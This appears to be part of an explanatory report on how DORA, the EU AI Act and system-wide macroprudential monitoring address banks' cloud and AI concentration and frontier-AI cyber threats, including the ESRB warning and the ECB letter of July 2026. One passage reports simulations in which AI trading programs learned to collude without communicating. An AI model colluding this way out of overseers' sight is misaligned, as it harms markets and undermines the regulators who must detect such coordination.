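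De Guindos was giving his own view, but only in a short remark in an answer about geopolitics. He did not mention banks' suppliers, how few there are or what might happen if one failed. In the same interview, he supported joint European financing for defence but proposed nothing similar for the cloud or AI. In November, Vujčić warned more directly about concentration in his first foreword to the ECB's Financial Stability Review, citing "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

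De Guindos's remark gained some support soon afterwards, when Anthropic withdrew its latest models over US export controls. A European supplier would not have had to obey those controls in the same way, but it would have been a substitute only if its models were about as good.

Switching to European suppliers would not by itself reduce concentration. Cloud computing and AI both need huge upfront investment, which favours a few large companies in Europe as it does elsewhere. If ten banks all moved from one American cloud to one European cloud, they would no longer be exposed to US government decisions, but the chance that they all fail together would still be 1 in 100, or higher if the new company had less experience. TARGET is European and publicly run, and its outage in 2025 still disrupted core markets. European suppliers would reduce both risks only if banks used them alongside the American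 ones and could switch between them quickly. Banks cannot yet do this for most critical functions.

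## DORA, the AI Act and system-wide monitoring of AI

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets common technology rules for banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU. It requires banks to plan for losing a cloud provider, although EU law cannot supply them with another. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models in every industry, including finance. Macroprudential authorities, such as the department de Guindos oversaw, look for risks that build up across many firms.

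At the ECB, the supervisors Tuominen and Elderson made the public case for DORA. Their arguments are not evidence of what de Guindos thought about it.

### What DORA requires

Suppose again that a Portuguese bank runs its payment system on an American company's cloud. DORA requires the bank to know which of its services depend on that cloud, to protect them and to have a plan for restoring them. The contract must give the bank the right to inspect the service and to leave. If the cloud fails badly enough, the bank must report the incident to its supervisor.

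Tuominen (2025) explained in *Operational resilience in the digital age* that banks used to report incidents under overlapping rules from the ECB, some countries and EU payments law. DORA replaced these with a single format, which makes it easier for authorities to exchange information in a crisis. DORA also covers failures not caused by an attack, which the ECB's old framework left out.

Banks have to list their technology contracts in a register, so supervisors can see which banks use the same provider. Systemically important banks must also hire outside hackers at least every three years to attack their live systems with the methods of real criminals. According to Tuominen, the first round of tests had started by March 2026, and more than 80 banking groups had received notice of a test.

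Under DORA, three EU agencies, one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, also choose the technology suppliers that matter most to finance and oversee them directly. This oversight has been fully running since January 2026 and covers 19 suppliers. The agencies can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier for withholding information, but they can't force it to follow a recommendation.

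If a provider refuses, supervisors can as a last resort order banks to stop using it. But as providers presumably know, most of the critical functions that banks have outsourced are hard or impossible to move, so the order could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do to people. A system that scores individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk, since a wrong score can shut someone out of a mortgage. The company that builds such a system has to use suitable data, test the system's accuracy, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. A bank that uses the system has to provide that person and monitor the system's performance, and a bank that builds its own has both sets of duties. National financial supervisors, not the ECB, enforce these duties at banks.

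The AI Act's high-risk category covers only part of what banks do with AI. It excludes the credit scoring of companies and fraud detection, which is one of banks' most common uses of AI. A model that underestimated the risk of lending to restaurant companies would not count as high-risk, no matter how many banks used it.

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their makers must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Makers of the most capable models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act calls these dangers "systemic risk", by which it means large-scale harm to health, safety or society, so a model could pose systemic risk in this sense without threatening any bank.

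The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the original timetable the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later. The credit-scoring duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

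### Looking across firms

Leitner and colleagues concluded in their 2024 study for the Financial Stability Review that authorities should monitor AI closely as it spreads through finance, and should consider new rules if market failures appear that existing bank regulation cannot address. A market failure is, roughly, a case where each firm acts sensibly for itself but the overall result is bad.

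Shared suppliers arguably already meet this condition, since a single bank has little reason to pay for a second cloud provider. DORA partly addresses this by letting authorities examine the shared provider, but it doesn't require any bank to buy a second service.

The study argued that AI becomes a danger to the whole system when many firms use it and few companies supply it. Elderson said in June 2026 that more than 85% of the banks under European supervision used AI. By November the share was above 90%, and 85% used generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers. The generative AI figure is more striking than those for AI overall, because banks had barely started using generative AI in 2024. None of these figures shows whose models the banks use.

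The ECB's newest study of the question, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), combines surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and a new indicator of how exposed companies are to AI's opportunities and risks. EconoTimes reports that a sizeable share of companies were exposed, mostly in information technology and finance. This industry-level information is useful, but a macroprudential authority also needs to know which banks use the same AI model.

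Roughly one EU company in five was using some form of AI in 2025, compared with about 13.5% a year earlier. Banks appear far ahead, but those the ECB supervises directly are mostly very large, and large companies in any sector are more likely to use at least one AI tool. The study warned that its survey results were not directly comparable because the surveys used different definitions and questions.

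The study also used Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot. Automation made up 39% of task-oriented conversations in August 2025, up from 27% in January, which suggests that people were handing over whole tasks more often instead of asking for help with them. If bank staff do the same, fewer of them will be able to take over when a model fails. But the data covered users of one chatbot, not banks, and were more than a year old when the study appeared.

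The study extends the 2024 argument by noting that AI can hurt a bank through its customers. A bank that uses no AI could still lose money if it has lent heavily to translation agencies and AI takes their business, and a register of technology contracts would not show this exposure.

Besides better data, the study recommended that authorities watch critical suppliers more closely, reform market safeguards and improve supervisors' skills and tools, according to EconoTimes. Leitner and colleagues had recommended only that authorities consider new rules if problems appeared, so the ECB's researchers have evidently become more worried.

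Supervisors also need to know what AI systems do. Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB as well as the ECB, said in September 2026 that AI was testing regulators' ability to spot risks that build up across many institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The ESRB's scientific advisers, whose report on AI came out in December 2025 (ESRB, 2025), have warned that firms with similar models could react to a shock in the same way and worsen price swings. Lagarde also cited simulations in which AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating. The problem is small for now, as only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI even partial authority over investment recommendations or trades.

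### Testing many banks at once

The ECB published work on system-wide cyber stress tests in March 2025. Its 2024 exercise had tested banks individually, which can miss problems that appear only when many banks fail together.

Suppose forty banks use the same payment software, and the software company's engineers can restore five banks a day. Each bank has promised its supervisor that it can recover within two days. If the supervisor tests the banks one at a time, every bank passes, because the engineers can restore a single bank on the first day. If an attack hits all forty at once, the engineers restore only ten within two days and need eight days to restore them all. The other thirty banks miss their target, although each bank's recovery plan was sound on its own.

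A system-wide test starts with one event that hits many banks and traces the damage. It would reveal the queue in this example, and it could also include banks that were never attacked but are waiting for payments from those that were. Getting the data is the hard part. The supervisor needs to know which banks use the software and how many customers the software company can help at once. DORA's register should help identify the banks, but a list of contracts won't show the company's capacity.

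### Four cases

The three tools cover different problems, and four invented cases show where each falls short.

| Case | DORA | AI Act | System-wide monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large cloud provider fails | Recovery plans, incident reports and oversight of the provider | Almost nothing | Which banks fail together |
| An AI supplier outside the 19 cuts off its service | Duties on the banks only | Duties on the model's maker, but none to keep the service running | Shared dependence, if the data exist |
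| A credit-scoring model is wrong | Little, as long as the system keeps running | Duties on data, accuracy and human oversight, for loans to individuals | The same lending mistake at many banks |
| A criminal uses AI to attack a bank | Defences, testing and recovery | Duties on the model's maker | Attacks on software that many banks share |

DORA suits the cloud outage best. Its main weakness there is that a rule does not guarantee a working plan. Tuominen reported in March 2026 that some banks were behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and on planning how to keep operating during a disruption. A bank would need those contracts and plans during the outage.

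An AI supplier could become important before the EU agencies choose to oversee it. The agencies consider how many important financial firms depend on a company and how hard it would be to replace, but they update their list only once a year, and banks' use of generative AI has outpaced those updates. If a bank uses an AI model through one of the 19 companies on the list, the agencies can look into the model's supplier through that company, since Tuominen said that subcontracting would be one of their priorities.

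In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two advanced models. Customers regained one of them weeks later, but only organisations vetted by the US government could use the other, The Brussels Times reported. EU oversight would probably not have prevented the suspension, because no European agency can overrule an American export order. A bank's own plan for working without the model would have helped, and DORA requires such a plan for critical functions whether or not the supplier is on the EU's list of critical providers.

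The faulty credit-scoring model is the hardest of the four to notice. The system still runs, no data has been stolen, and the bank may have no incident to report under DORA. The AI Act does address the quality of such models, but mainly to protect the people they score. If a model is too generous to everyone, the loss falls on the bank. On the postponed timetable, the Act's credit-scoring duties would also not yet apply to a model that failed in 2026. The main defence at a single bank is therefore ordinary banking supervision, which already examines how banks judge borrowers. Macroprudential monitoring matters if several banks bought the same model.

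Criminals won't obey the AI Act, so its value against attacks depends on the companies that make the models. These companies can refuse dangerous requests or close accounts, but not once a criminal has downloaded a copy of the model. DORA does more because it strengthens banks' own defences, whichever model an attacker uses. It may help less against fraud like the case Elderson described, where criminals used AI to invent thousands of borrowers. They exploited the bank's customer identity checks, which can fail even when its network security is excellent.

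### Capital buffers

Macroprudential authorities' best-known tool is the capital buffer, an extra layer of capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, who bear losses first. Buffers protect against only some of these cases.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of consumer loans and its scoring model predicts that 2% of them will default. In fact 4% do, and the bank loses half of each bad loan. Its losses are 10 billion × 0.04 × 0.5 = €200 million instead of the predicted €100 million. A capital buffer of €300 million covers the extra €100 million, so the bank can keep operating.

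Suppose the same bank's payment system is down for a week. Compensation and lost fees cost it €20 million, a small fraction of the buffer, but its customers can't pay their rent. Doubling the buffer would not restore the system any sooner. Elderson said in Zurich that a well-capitalised bank with plenty of cash could still be unable to operate.

Capital helps a little in an outage, since depositors are less likely to panic if they trust the bank is solvent. But an authority that has relied mostly on capital buffers needs other tools for operational risk, such as recovery targets, tests and backup arrangements between banks.

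### Has DORA worked so far?

DORA has given supervisors better information. Tuominen's finding that IT changes caused 38% of banks' major incidents in 2025 came from the law's wider reporting rules. The ECB's earlier figures would not have included a payment system crash caused by an update rather than an attack.

The 38% figure also complicates the ECB's advice on AI. The ECB wants banks to patch faster, and every patch is a change to a bank's systems. The figure doesn't separate patches from larger projects, such as moving to a new payment system, so it doesn't show that patching is dangerous. But a bank that patches twice as fast by skipping tests may swap one kind of outage for another. Banks could offset this risk by making fewer other changes. The British bank HSBC paused non-mandatory system changes in December 2026 for a cybersecurity push, according to EconoTimes.

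It is much harder to judge whether DORA has made banks safer. Elderson gave it part of the credit for pushing criminals towards easier targets. That is plausible, but the law had applied for less than 17 months, and most of the efforts he described predated it. The new reporting rules also prevent a simple comparison of cyber incidents before and after DORA.

The hacker tests have a similar timing problem. AI models have become much better at hacking within months, while DORA requires a test at least once every three years. A bank that passed in 2025 has learned little about the attacks it will face in 2027. Supervisors can demand more frequent tests, but each one occupies specialists who would otherwise be fixing flaws.

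Banks have also complained about how the ECB applies the law. When the ECB consulted on its guide to cloud outsourcing, industry respondents objected that parts of the draft went beyond DORA or conflicted with it. The ECB replied that the guide explains its understanding of the rules and is not legally binding. Elderson made a similar point in June 2026 about the ECB's recommended good practices, which a bank can ignore if its own practices suit its risks.

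This reply is legally correct but doesn't fully answer the complaint. The supervisors who write the guide also score each bank every year, so a bank that departs from it will expect to have to justify doing so, and its lawyers may see little practical difference between advice and a rule.

### The ESRB's warning and the ECB's letter

The ESRB's General Board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026). De Guindos sat on the board as ECB Vice-President at the time of the March rating but had left before the June one.

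The board then adopted the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), dated 25 June and published on 7 July. It mainly concerns payment and settlement systems and other shared market infrastructure. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary, operators should review their cyber defences with frontier models in mind, and the authorities that oversee them should make sure the systems are protected. The warning does not require authorities to act or explain why they haven't, as an ESRB recommendation would.

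The three EU agencies that oversee technology providers under DORA backed the warning the same day. They were also asking those providers how they managed AI-aided cyber risks and would keep their services running, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*. They later told financial firms to set up arrangements for managing the risk "without delay" and explained how to adapt their DORA controls to it, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*. Using DORA is probably the quickest way to respond, since it already requires firms to keep their defences up to date and a new law would take years.

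The ECB's letter to bank chief executives, also dated 7 July, had more force. Elderson had announced it on 3 June, a week after de Guindos made a much less specific call for more investment. The letter required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October with measures, resources, deadlines and the people responsible. The plans were to prioritise faster patching, better monitoring with AI and closer checks on suppliers, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). The letter (ECB, 2026) also listed replacing outdated technology, managing crises and sharing information between firms.

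The ECB moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up staff, and offered to consider other changes case by case. AFME, a trade group for Europe's large banks, asked the ECB to go further by cancelling the questionnaire and delaying relevant on-site inspections and DORA's hacker tests, arguing that these compete for the same specialists.

AFME has a good case on the questionnaire, which mostly describes what a bank already has. Its case is weaker on the hacker tests, which are one of the few ways to find out whether a bank's defences work. A short delay seems reasonable for a bank making urgent repairs, but delaying every test would leave supervisors relying on what banks say about themselves just as attackers are improving.

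On 7 December, Buch said the ECB was still assessing the plans and would share its findings with the banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Supervisors are discussing each plan with the bank that wrote it, and the ECB is comparing the plans to find common weaknesses. The comparison is the part of this work closest to de Guindos's old job. It could show, for example, that thirty banks all plan to call the same security company in an emergency, a problem that may not be apparent from any single plan.
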